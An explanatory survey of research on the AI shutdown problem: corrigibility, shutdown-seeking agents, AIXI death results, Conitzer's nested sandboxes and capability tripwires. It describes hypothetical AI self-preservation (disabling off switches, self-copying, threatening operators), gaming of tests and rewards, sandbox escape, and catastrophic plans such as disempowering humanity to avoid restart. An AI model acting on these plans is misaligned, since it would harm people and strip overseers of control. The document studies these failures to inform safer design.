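# Whether a superintelligence could end itself without harming others, and how to design agents that accept shutdown safely

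## The question and the ideas it needs

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that does useful work, stops when the people responsible for it tell it to, and does not try to prevent or bring about that order. Researchers have worked on it mainly with future systems in mind, including a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Shutdown here means stopping an AI agent so that it takes no further action. It may be permanent or temporary, as when a program suspends itself to disk and someone restarts it later. Self-termination is shutdown that the agent itself brings about.

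An AI that wants to survive may resist shutdown. Giving it the goal of being shut down could remove that motive, but it may then do damage to make sure that happens. Even an AI that stops promptly and willingly can hurt people who were relying on it to keep running.

"Wants" is shorthand here. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) suggests that readers who object to saying that machines want things should imagine an agent that acts as if it wanted them. The same arguments apply to such an agent.

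### Harm before, during and after a shutdown

A shutdown can hurt people at three different times, and a design that prevents harm at one may do nothing about the other two.

An agent can do harm before a shutdown by trying to prevent it or bring it about. According to Thornley, an agent that resists could disable its off switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to new servers or block people's access to its power source. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, worries that an agent that seeks shutdown might first make major changes in the world to ensure its plan for getting shut down succeeds.

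An agent that ends itself can harm others through the method it uses. If it is told only to make sure that it is off, it has no particular reason to choose a harmless method. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tyler gives the example of a machine that destroys itself with a nuclear bomb.

Harm after a shutdown comes from what the agent leaves behind. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which most later work on the shutdown problem builds on, describes an agent partway through constructing a building. If the agent lets go of all its heavy machinery as soon as it receives the shutdown signal, it may endanger people nearby. Conitzer describes a slower version, in which people come to depend on a powerful AI for many things, perhaps even their survival, and it finally works out how to switch itself off.

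Some harms fall into more than one of these categories. For example, an agent may create or direct other AI systems, known as subagents, which may continue its original task after it has stopped. The agent prepares for this before the shutdown, but the effects on people come afterwards.

It also matters who gets hurt. The operator is the person or body entitled to stop or correct the agent. Third parties are anyone else who may be affected by the stop or the events leading to it. Threats meant to prevent a shutdown will tend to target operators, because they can carry it out. A crane that halts mid-swing or a service that vanishes mostly harms third parties, who may have had no say and no warning.

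### Why an agent with an ordinary task might resist

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues a sub-goal as a means to something else. Much of the theory models an agent as a maximiser of expected utility. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how well the outcome serves the agent's final goals. For each available action, the agent averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average.

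In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard illustration. He wrote that a robot sent out with the sole directive of fetching coffee will have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. His shorter version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", has become a slogan in the field.

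To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose the robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and every other outcome at 0. It always succeeds if it keeps running, but it believes there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way.

- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9.
- If it disables the switch first, and the delay spoils the errand one time in a hundred, its expected utility is 0.99.

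So the robot disables the switch, even though survival has no value of its own in this calculation. The robot would turn itself off at once if that were the best way to get coffee delivered. Russell and his co-authors likewise point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a robot otherwise completely indifferent between life and death must still avoid death if death would keep it from its goal.

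The argument does not depend on coffee. Omohundro (2008) had already made it about a chess-playing robot, which without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis. In the wording that Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes, there are several instrumental values that would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Staying in operation is the obvious candidate, and gathering resources is another. (Thorstad himself doubts that the thesis proves as much as its users need, since an agent may have several final goals and some of them may count against self-preservation.)

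"A wide range" is weaker than "all". Russell's claim in his book *Human Compatible* covers "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer points to that qualifier because the goal of being shut down is an exception to the claim. An agent with that goal does not need to keep running once it can reach the off switch. If it cannot reach the switch, it may still need power, resources or influence over people.

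Self-preservation can also become more than a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a learning agent that confuses the value of reaching a goal with the value of getting closer to it. Suppose the human's goal is for this agent to shut down. The agent credits itself for each step towards shutdown, so it has a reason to stay on indefinitely and keep getting credit. This small example shows that an agent given the goal of shutting down may still not do so.

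### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. Their definition has four parts, which they present as a minimum:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
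4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

They want an agent that has no incentive to resist, which is a stronger demand than an agent that has an incentive to resist but cannot. So they reject adding penalties for deception to an agent's utility function. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways to influence their beliefs that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Even if the search fails, they argue, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them.

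Corrigibility is a broad notion, and the same paper uses the shutdown problem as a small model of it. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The task is to write a utility function that meets five requirements. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the button is pressed, but no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. It must favour building subagents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must lead the agent to pursue its normal goal. The paper found no utility function that met all five requirements, and Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility with a paraphrase of the list.

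Thornley's statement of the problem is shorter, and much of the recent literature starts from it. The problem is to design agents that

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. don't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

The third condition rules out trivial solutions, such as an agent that is easy to turn off because it never does anything. Thornley worries that if developers have to choose between agents that are only safe to stop and agents that are only useful, some will choose the useful ones. Simple systems can easily meet the first two conditions. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero meets them because it doesn't know that people could turn it off and can't interfere. The problem arises with agents that know about the shutdown button and can interfere with its use.

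Thornley's version leaves out some of what corrigibility includes, such as repairing a broken shutdown button and keeping subagents obedient. That omission matters for harm after a shutdown. In the formal model in *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt distinguish the agent's decision to obey a shutdown request from whether the agent and all its subagents have actually stopped. An agent may decide to obey while subagents it created earlier, which take no orders, keep running.

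The second condition is also open to dispute. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, arguing that it may not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This matters for self-termination because an agent that discovers it has become dangerous would be allowed to cause the button to be pressed under Thorstad's version but not under Thornley's.

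Thornley's three conditions don't cover what a shutdown does to other people, so an agent could satisfy all three and still drop a steel beam on a passer-by as it halts. Some later formulations add this requirement. The first condition in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is that people can *safely* turn the agent off, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) suggests counting a state as safe only if the agent shuts down harmlessly in it. A designer still has to work out which shutdowns are harmless and how to convey that to a machine.

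### Two parts of the design problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, divides the work in two.

The first part is to find a goal that really means "suspend safely". He calls this a shutdown utility function. Its best attainable outcome is that the agent suspends itself, perhaps after winding up its plans in progress, and does nothing else. The hard part is getting the agent to do nothing else. If the goal is carelessly written, the agent might leave a hidden copy of itself to finish its old task, or seize everything within reach to be more certain that the original stays off.

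The second part is to switch the agent to this goal at the right moment. The button should determine whether the agent pursues its ordinary goal or the shutdown goal, and the agent should have no reason to press the button or guard it. In harder versions of the problem, the agent must also want the button to exist, repair it if it is damaged, and design its plans from the start so that it can abandon them safely.

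The coffee robot shows why the second part is difficult. In the earlier example, the robot got 0 if someone switched it off, so it guarded the switch. Suppose the designers overcorrect and make being switched off worth 2, while a delivered coffee is still worth 1. If the robot simply runs its errand, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone presses the switch, and its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. If it frightens its operators enough to raise that chance to 80 per cent, its expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, so it frightens them. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When the reward for shutdown is low enough, the agent will give up some reward to make the press less likely, and when it is high enough, the agent will do the same to make the press more likely. They call the second case potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its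 own button might do deliberate harm to get its programmers to press it.

Yudkowsky's division corresponds fairly well to the three times when harm can occur. An agent's behavior before a shutdown depends mostly on the second part, whether it has anything to gain from influencing the button. What happens during and after the shutdown depends mostly on the first part. Soares and colleagues concentrate on the second part. They assume that the programmers already have a satisfactory shutdown utility function, and concede in a footnote that this is unrealistic.

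### Four attitudes to being stopped

The main proposals differ in the attitude that they would give an agent towards its own shutdown.

One way to make an agent accept shutdown is to make it want to be shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AIs whose only final goal is being shut down, with barriers that block shutdown until the AI has done useful work.

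Another idea is indifference. Stuart Armstrong's technique, which Soares and colleagues analyse, adjusts the agent's utilities so that it values being stopped and carrying on equally.

Thornley has since proposed agents with no preference about how long they run. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible course of an agent's operation from start to shutdown.

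*The Off-Switch Game*, by Russell and his co-authors, proposes an agent that defers to humans because it remains uncertain about what they want and treats their decision to switch it off as evidence that stopping is better.

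## Giving an AI the goal of being shut down

A shutdown-seeking agent is one whose only or highest final goal is to be shut down. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, it has no reason to guard its off switch, and it will use the switch if it can reach it.

A machine whose only goal is to be shut down doesn't sound very useful, so much of the work on this idea concerns how to get useful work from the machine first. An agent that can't get itself shut down might resort to making threats, copying itself or using destructive methods. The idea's defenders concede some version of this danger, but they still think the goal of being shut down is more tolerable than the goal of surviving.

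### How a reward scale can make an agent seek death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) expressed the idea mathematically in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a general-purpose agent that learns from rewards. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations exactly, but theorists use it to work out what an extremely capable reward-seeking agent would do.

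At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know which world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and shifts weight away from programs that predict badly. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards less than earlier ones.

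Some of those programs stop producing output at some point, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to keep them in the mix. This means that the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Suppose that after some action it gives one percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3, and everything else zero. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. In symbols, the chance of death after a history h and an action a is

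L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where ν is the agent's model of the world and the sum runs over all possible percepts e. The reason for calling this death is that an agent, in this model, is just a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on and the agent never acts again.

When AIXI adds up its rewards, it counts only futures in which percepts keep arriving, so a future that has ended contributes nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that this is the same as giving death a reward of zero. Replacing the missing probability with an explicit death state, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of 0 at every step, does not change the value of any policy.

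The reward for death stays at 0, so adding the same constant to all other rewards changes what such an agent prefers, though adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0.

For example, suppose an agent expects a reward of −0.5 at every step for as long as it runs, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Living forever is then worth

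−0.5 − 0.45 − 0.405 − … = −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5,

while dying at once is worth 0. The agent takes the action that kills it. If its designers add 1 to every reward, living is worth +5, dying is still worth 0, and the agent avoids that action. (Martin and colleagues use a weighted average instead of a plain sum, which turns −5 into −0.5 and leaves the comparison as it was.)

Their theorems about seeking and avoiding death apply to an agent that already knows exactly how its world works. AIXI has to learn this, and it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it starts out evenly split between a world with a 1 per cent chance of death at each step and an otherwise identical world with no such risk. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the risky world a probability of only about 27 per cent, even if that is the world it lives in. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death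 on the course it is following falls to zero in the long run, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, provided it has never jumped. Each time a death-seeking AIXI survived an unreliable method of shutting itself down, it would presumably trust that method less and have more reason to try another.

Hutter has since questioned the interpretation behind these results. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the missing probability can equally represent ignorance. Some of AIXI's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, which needn't mean that the agent is about to die, and they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. One way to act under that kind of ignorance is to assume the worst about whatever comes next. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst is a reward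 of 0 forever, so the agent behaves just as it does when it treats the missing probability as death. When they run from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, which is worth −10 at the discount used above. The agent in the example would then rather go on living at −5. (Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that such pessimism is the right response to ignorance.)

It is not clear that negative rewards alone would make AIXI seek death. A designer can avoid the dispute by explicitly including a death state in the agent's world, giving it a reward of 0, and making every other reward negative. The agent then prefers shutdown because 0 is higher than any negative reward.

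### Shutdown as payment for work

The example also shows how to get work out of such an agent. Suppose it can't shut itself down, but its operators offer to do so after ten more steps. It would lose about 3.26 over those ten steps, less than the 5 it would lose by running forever, so it accepts.

Goldstein and Robinson base their proposal on this kind of bargain, which they call "beneficial goal misalignment". Designers usually try to match an AI's goals to human goals, which are hard to state and hard to achieve. Goldstein and Robinson instead suggest a goal that people don't share, but which is harmless in itself and easy to state and reach. An AI with such a goal would ordinarily be pointless to build, but the barriers to shutdown give it a reason to work.

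Their AI therefore has the goal of shutting down, but it operates in what they call an unfriendly environment, where it ideally can't shut itself down until it develops some dangerous capability.

- **The safe.** Developers who worry about hacking put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. An AI that can't hack does the tasks. One that learns to hack opens the safe and switches itself off.
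- **The website.** If the worry is internet access, developers post the shutdown procedure on a website. An AI that gets online looks it up and uses it.
- **The locked room.** A robot works in a locked room with a single door, and a clearly marked shutdown button waits in the room beyond. If the robot escapes, the first thing it finds is the button.

An order can also be a barrier to shutdown. Developers might train an AI to obey commands and then command it not to shut down. The AI could then shut down only by learning to disobey.

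Goldstein and Robinson claim that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals, that an agent seeking it is less likely to pursue its goal to dangerous extremes, and that this goal can serve as an alarm for dangerous capabilities.

### Is shutdown an easy goal to specify?

Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest counting an AI as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. To train an AI to have this goal, developers could put a shutdown button in the training environment and give a large reward for every press. The same goal would work for an AI built for any job, whereas a carefully designed goal about paperclips wouldn't help someone building an AI to run a business.

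Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) adds a test in which the AI is given a chance to shut itself down, to see whether it does. This is better than most tests of what an AI wants, since an AI that secretly wants to keep running can pass only by stopping. But such an AI might be willing to stop if it expected its operators to restart it, which they would have to do to get any work out of it. Goldstein and Robinson say their own proposal doesn't do much about an AI that behaves well during testing in order to be released.

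Training could also instil the wrong goal. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value the pressing itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button from the power so that it can keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that the negative rewards studied by Martin and colleagues might fix this by building the preference for shutdown into the reward scale instead of attaching it to a button. They also worry that an AI might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, which would give it a reason to get itself restarted.

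A commenter on the forum draft of Goldstein and Robinson's paper was more pessimistic, arguing that an AI trained on many kinds of task would learn to use the shutdown button only in the training world where pressing it was rewarded. Anywhere else, it would immediately notice the difference and have no reason to look for a button. This is a serious objection to training the goal in a toy environment, but it doesn't show that every training method would fail.

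An agent given credit for steps towards shutdown may also stay on to collect that credit, a problem raised in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy). The paper identifies two conditions that make this kind of mistake especially harmful. The true goal brings a large reward but the agent can't reach it often, and some step towards it is worth little in itself but easy to repeat. Shutdown meets the first condition, because an agent that stops for good can collect the reward only once. The paper cites an AI that other researchers trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people's judgements. The player has to cross a ladder to get a key, but the reward function gave credit for being at the top of the ladder, so the AI climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

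This matters most if developers teach the goal through human ratings of progress. If they instead write the reward by hand and give it only when the AI shuts down, the AI can't collect reward by stalling just short of shutdown, but it may find it very hard to learn from such a rare reward.

### Why a stopped agent can't entrench

Entrenchment means that an agent that has already reached its goal spends more and more effort making that outcome more certain. Goldstein and Robinson derive it from three assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, it never assigns zero probability to anything that could happen, and it cares only about reaching at least some target, so it loses nothing by overshooting.

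Suppose the target is a thousand paperclips. After making them, the agent still sees a small chance that it has miscounted, so it makes more. With a million paperclips it may be 99.999 per cent sure of success, but making more would raise that probability further, so it keeps using resources until it competes with people for them. Changing the target to *exactly* a thousand paperclips removes the reason to make spares, but the agent can still become more certain by recounting them.

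An agent that has shut down can't do any of this, so it has to take any precautions before the attempt that succeeds. Goldstein and Robinson add a point that they trace to Descartes. An agent can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it has to be running to believe anything, whereas it could wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips.

Before pressing the button, an agent might worry that it would get only one attempt, and so try to remove everyone who could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is usually a bad bet, because people may notice and stop it. Whether their reply works depends on the odds. Suppose, for example, that pressing the button now has a 99 per cent chance of working, and that overpowering the operators first would raise this to 99.9 per cent.

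- If the operators have a 2 per cent chance of blocking the agent for good while it prepares, preparing gives an overall chance of 0.98 × 0.999, or about 97.9 per cent. It should just press the button.
- If they have only a 0.1 per cent chance of blocking it, preparing gives 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8 per cent. It should prepare.

The argument is therefore weakest for a superintelligence, which people would have little chance of blocking. Operators can improve the odds by making the button very reliable and by letting the agent try again if it fails. Goldstein and Robinson note that operators can also let the agent shut down if they catch it trying to disempower them.

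It also matters whether the agent wants temporary or permanent shutdown. An agent that intends to restart later has a reason to protect itself while it is off, for instance by setting up cyber defences so that nobody can disable it permanently. This is more likely if it also has another goal to pursue after it restarts. Goldstein and Robinson think that an agent seeking permanent shutdown would have less reason to entrench itself.

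### Tripwires that the AI wants to set off

A tripwire stops an AI once it gains a specified dangerous capability. AI companies have used the word a little differently. In the safety frameworks that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described, "tripwire capabilities" are those that could pose catastrophic risks and would require a company to adopt strong protective measures. People have to detect the capability and then respond. Conitzer notes that they may not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to hide the capability.

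A shutdown-seeking AI would reveal some of its own capabilities, so developers wouldn't have to detect them. If it had to hack a system to shut itself down, it would have a strong reason to try, and its shutdown would show developers that it could hack. Goldstein and Robinson regard this as perhaps the biggest advantage of their proposal, because it would keep working after developers had released the AI and could no longer watch it closely. Martin and colleagues had already tentatively suggested that an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself until it was superintelligent. Nobody would have to define or enforce a limit on its self-improvement. They added that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

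*Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post, is named after a cartoon character who wants to stop existing as soon as he has done his job. It describes several kinds of tripwire. The AI can shut itself down by solving a "tripwire problem". This problem should be too hard for the AI in normal operation, but solvable long before the AI becomes dangerous.

- A generally difficult problem puts a ceiling on how capable the AI can become.
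- An easy problem slightly outside the AI's permitted subject catches it thinking about things it shouldn't.
- A problem that only an AI aware of its own situation could even notice catches that awareness when it appears.

There may be no problem of the right difficulty, because an AI too weak to solve a given problem may also be too weak to be useful, and an AI that can solve it may already be out of control.

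Tripwires could also encourage the hacking ability they are meant to detect, because an AI that can shut itself down only by hacking has a reason to learn to hack. Goldstein and Robinson answer that hacking is useful for almost any goal, so other AIs would have much the same motive, and a shutdown-seeking AI would at least use the skill only to shut itself down. In their forum draft, they also proposed a different goal, "shut down if you can", which they interpret as "either don't develop the dangerous capability, or shut down". An AI with this goal has no reason to learn to hack, since it can satisfy the goal by never learning.

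But if the AI already gets what it wants by remaining unable to hack, offering to shut it down in return for work gives it no reason to do the work, so it needs some other motive.

### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer describes an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do something useful if it can't achieve the first. He compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. A weak AI can't shut itself down, so it pursues the secondary goal. If the AI is much more powerful than its developers expected, it shuts itself down, and they lose only the work it would have done.

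He wants the AI to stop "gracefully and quickly", without changing much in the world. This is hard to define precisely in a goal, so he also arranges the AI's surroundings to help. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments.

The inner sandbox is deliberately a little weak, just strong enough that the AI's developers would start to worry if it got out. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the inner and outer sandboxes. The outer sandbox is as hard and slow to escape as its builders can make it. People give the AI tasks and receive its answers through a narrow interface, perhaps limited to text.

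An AI with any dangerous ability should be able to use it to escape the inner sandbox before it can use it to do harm. To guard against unrestricted internet access, developers can set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it causes anyone to visit. This might also catch an AI that is good at manipulating people, since it could presumably persuade someone to open a web page. Developers could also set puzzles about what other people are thinking and release any AI that solves them. The puzzles must be easier than manipulating the operators, or the AI will do that instead.

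Conitzer also suggests making the AI's goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down". An AI that aims only to press the button may find a way to do so without stopping, and one that aims only to be off may choose a destructive method.

### What the safety proof assumes

Conitzer tries to state the conditions under which this arrangement would guarantee safety. He describes each AI by a capabilities vector, a list of scores for its various abilities, and counts one vector as strictly lower than another if every score in it is lower. He then assumes that for every dangerous vector c there is a strictly lower vector a such that:

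- (a) any AI with abilities at or above a can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point try an AI with abilities b, between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful;
- (c) that AI will immediately break out of the inner sandbox and press the button;
- (d) the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

His informal theorem is that, under these assumptions, developers will never create an AI with dangerous abilities. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose they do create one, with abilities c. By (b), they had earlier tried a weaker AI, with abilities b. By (a), that AI could break out of the inner sandbox, and by (c) it did so at once and pressed the button. By (d), the developers then stopped creating stronger AI, so they can't have created the one with abilities c.

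Conitzer uses this simple argument to show how much would have to go right, not as evidence that the outcome will be good.

Assumption (a) requires builders to anticipate every dangerous combination of abilities. Suppose an AI would be dangerous with a score of 9 for hacking and 2 for persuasion. It couldn't use an exit whose puzzle requires a score of 5 for persuasion. The builders need one exit for an AI that is excellent at hacking but can't persuade anybody, another for an AI that is excellent at manipulation but can't write code, and more for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

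Under assumption (b), progress has to come in small steps. If one AI is too weak to escape the inner sandbox and the next is already dangerous, builders get no warning. They can leave more room for error by weakening the inner sandbox, but the AI will then stop earlier and do less work. They must also finish testing each AI before they try a stronger one.

Assumption (c) is about whether the AI has the goal its developers meant to give it. Conitzer gives the example of a language model that has learned from earlier training to complete every objective it receives. If someone then tells it that its top objective is to shut down and its second is to do a job, it may first do the job as well as possible, perhaps making major changes in the world, and only then shut down. An AI may also appear to have the right goal in every test but behave differently elsewhere.

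Assumption (d) is about what people will do, and Conitzer phrases it in terms of "we." For the conclusion to hold everywhere, "we" has to include every developer capable of building a dangerous AI, because one company's restraint is not enough if a competitor carries on.

He also considers a more modest claim, that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures can help and never hurts. This can't always be true, because an uncontrolled AI might turn out well for everyone, and shutting it down would then be a loss. He would have to assume that people prefer not to take that chance. The modest claim can still hold if the builders make some mistakes. If they overlook one dangerous ability, the AI may develop another that they did plan for, and shut down in time.

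### Whether the AI would do any work

An AI with this pair of goals might spend all its time trying to get out. Conitzer thinks today's language models might well do this if someone set the scheme up naively, but that designers could make the AI's best choice to try briefly, then give up and do its job.

Whether an AI with the primary goal of being shut down will do useful work depends on how much more it values shutdown than the work. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 to the AI and an hour of useful work is worth 1. An hour spent trying to get shut down is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. After enough failures, the AI will put its chances lower than that and start work. But if shutdown takes absolute priority, no amount of work can make up for missing even the smallest chance of it, and an AI that never rules out success will never start work. So shutdown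 should be worth much more than the work, but not infinitely more. Its value should also fall with each hour of delay by more than an hour's work is worth. Otherwise, an AI that could already shut itself down would finish its job first.

A commenter on the Meeseeks post argued that a clever AI would refuse the bargain. People have a reason to create an AI that will work in return for being shut down, and such an AI would rather not exist, so it might adopt a policy of never cooperating. The post's author replied that an AI capable of this reasoning is already too capable, and that it should shut down without doing the task. The design would then still serve as a tripwire, but it would not get any work out of such an AI. Another commenter objected on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes not to exist, and the author added the possibility of suffering to the post's list of problems.

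Goldstein and Robinson describe the lost work as a safety tax, the performance given up to obtain a safety property. A high tax is dangerous because some companies will avoid it by building AIs without the safeguard. To lower it, they suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Once developers have used them to check that their methods are safe, they can build AIs with ordinary goals for everyday use. Goldstein and Robinson admit that these everyday AIs would lack the tripwire.

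Developers might also have trouble removing an AI's shutdown goal if they change their minds. The AI may resist, because without that goal it is less likely to shut down. This means the AI will let operators stop it but may not let them correct it. Goldstein and Robinson accept this and say that their approach doesn't require corrigibility.

The hardest question is what operators should do after an AI has shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson treat an early shutdown as a harmless way to learn that the environment wasn't good enough, after which developers can improve the design and try again. Conitzer worries that developers might waste this warning by simply restarting the AI with a stronger inner sandbox. Under pressure from competitors, they might do this repeatedly until the only AI that can still get out is one that can do serious damage. Studying each shutdown before restarting would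 help, but he expects that an unanticipated dangerous ability would probably still appear eventually.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law should govern the stopping of AI agents, singles out the assumption that developers will stop after such an event as one that "no engineer can supply". If designers can't build an agent that is guaranteed to stop, the study recommends that regulators limit in advance what the system can do and add outside controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

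## How an AI's pursuit of its own shutdown could harm others

An AI that wants to be shut down is probably safest with a working off button within reach. But its operators keep the button out of reach to give it a reason to work, so the AI may look for other ways to stop running. Even if it can reach the button, it may doubt that pressing the button will keep it off.

### Making sure that nobody restarts it

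People can restart an AI that has been switched off if they have kept a copy of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. An AI that wants to stay off forever therefore has to consider whether people will restart it. In the forum discussion of Goldstein and Robinson's draft, one commenter argued that such an AI might permanently disempower humanity before shutting down, to eliminate the small chance that someone would revive it. Another suggested that it might start a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to repair it or supply it with power.

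To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI has two options.

- It can press the button, which keeps it off for good with probability 0.99.
- It can first disable everyone who could restart it. If this succeeds, it stays off for good with probability 0.9999. If people catch it, they may keep it running or restart it later to study it, and the probability falls to 0.5.

Let s be the chance that the attempt to disable people succeeds. The harmful plan then gives the AI a 0.9999s + 0.5(1 − s) chance of staying off, which is better than 0.99 when

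s > (0.99 − 0.5) / (0.9999 − 0.5) ≈ 0.98.

If the harmful plan has a 90 per cent chance of success, it is worth about 0.95 to the AI, which does better by pressing the button. At 99 per cent, the plan is worth about 0.995, and the AI does better by attacking. Attacking gains it only half a percentage point over pressing the button, but its calculation gives no weight to the harm to people.

Goldstein and Robinson's earlier reply that people might block the AI therefore works here only while s is below 0.98, and s rises as the AI becomes more capable. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, sets a stricter standard. The AI's goal must be "omni-safe", meaning that the AI would shut down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome through a simple action. This is like setting s to 1, so that the AI runs no risk of being caught. The goal of staying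 off forever does not meet this standard.

Operators can change some of the other numbers. If they could raise the button's reliability to 0.999, perhaps by deleting the weights after each shutdown, the AI would need a 99.8 per cent chance of success before it attacked. But deleting the weights would prevent them from studying the AI or using it again.

Letting an AI shut down once people catch it, as Goldstein and Robinson suggest, could limit the immediate damage, but an AI that expects this leniency has less to lose by attacking. If it still had a 95 per cent chance of staying shut down after being caught, it would attack even if its chance of success were only 80 per cent.

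Slime Mold Time Mold argues that wanting to die is safer than wanting to sleep. An AI that wants undisturbed sleep might build a secure chamber, post robot guards and kill every human, while an AI that wants to die would need none of this. The argument assumes that nobody can undo the AI's death, but if a program has backups, its death is much like sleep because someone could restore it.

A more promising goal is for the AI to want only its current run to end, without caring whether anyone starts another. If the button reliably ends the run, the AI gains nothing by disabling people first, and the attempt might fail, however capable the AI is. Eric Zhang, who wrote *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, defended his proposal in roughly this way. He had in mind a very short-sighted AI that shuts itself down as soon as it can. He was answering a critic who claimed that any other version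 of the desire to stop would lead the AI to blow up the world while ending itself.

The goal's wording matters. If the AI instead wants to have been off at least once, it has already achieved this after a restart, so it has no reason to work for another shutdown or set off a tripwire. If its designers also gave it a secondary goal, as Conitzer proposes, it now has only that goal to pursue and has the usual reason to stop people from switching it off. It might arrange its own restart before it first shuts down. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft noted both this problem and the opposite one, in which an AI that values every shutdown gains control of the switch and turns itself off and on forever.

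Tying the goal to the current run avoids both problems, because each restart begins a new run for the AI to end. The AI would still be indifferent to anything that happens after it stops, including the effects of whatever it leaves behind.

A reader of Arbital's page suggested giving the AI a goal that it meets once its shutdown routine is more than 99.999 per cent likely to run. Such an AI has no reason to make shutdown any more certain than that. But if a harmless plan and a harmful one both pass the threshold, it could choose either. And if the threshold applied to staying off permanently, a button that worked 99 per cent of the time would fall short, so the AI would have to do more than press it.

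### Destructive methods

An AI that cares only about being off has no reason to prefer a shutdown button to a bomb. Goldstein and Robinson concede that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. It might also cause mass deaths without a weapon. Zhang's critic imagined an AI that infects its operators with a suicidal cult, which they are then free to spread to the rest of humanity. The AI has no reason to prevent those further deaths, even though it gains nothing from them.

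Slime Mold Time Mold is more optimistic, partly because of what AI systems have done in games. In *Road Runner*, for example, an AI killed its own character at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. But no way of dying in the game could have hurt anyone outside it. The example is evidence that an AI may discover self-termination when doing so serves its goal, but it is little evidence of which method the AI would choose in the real world.

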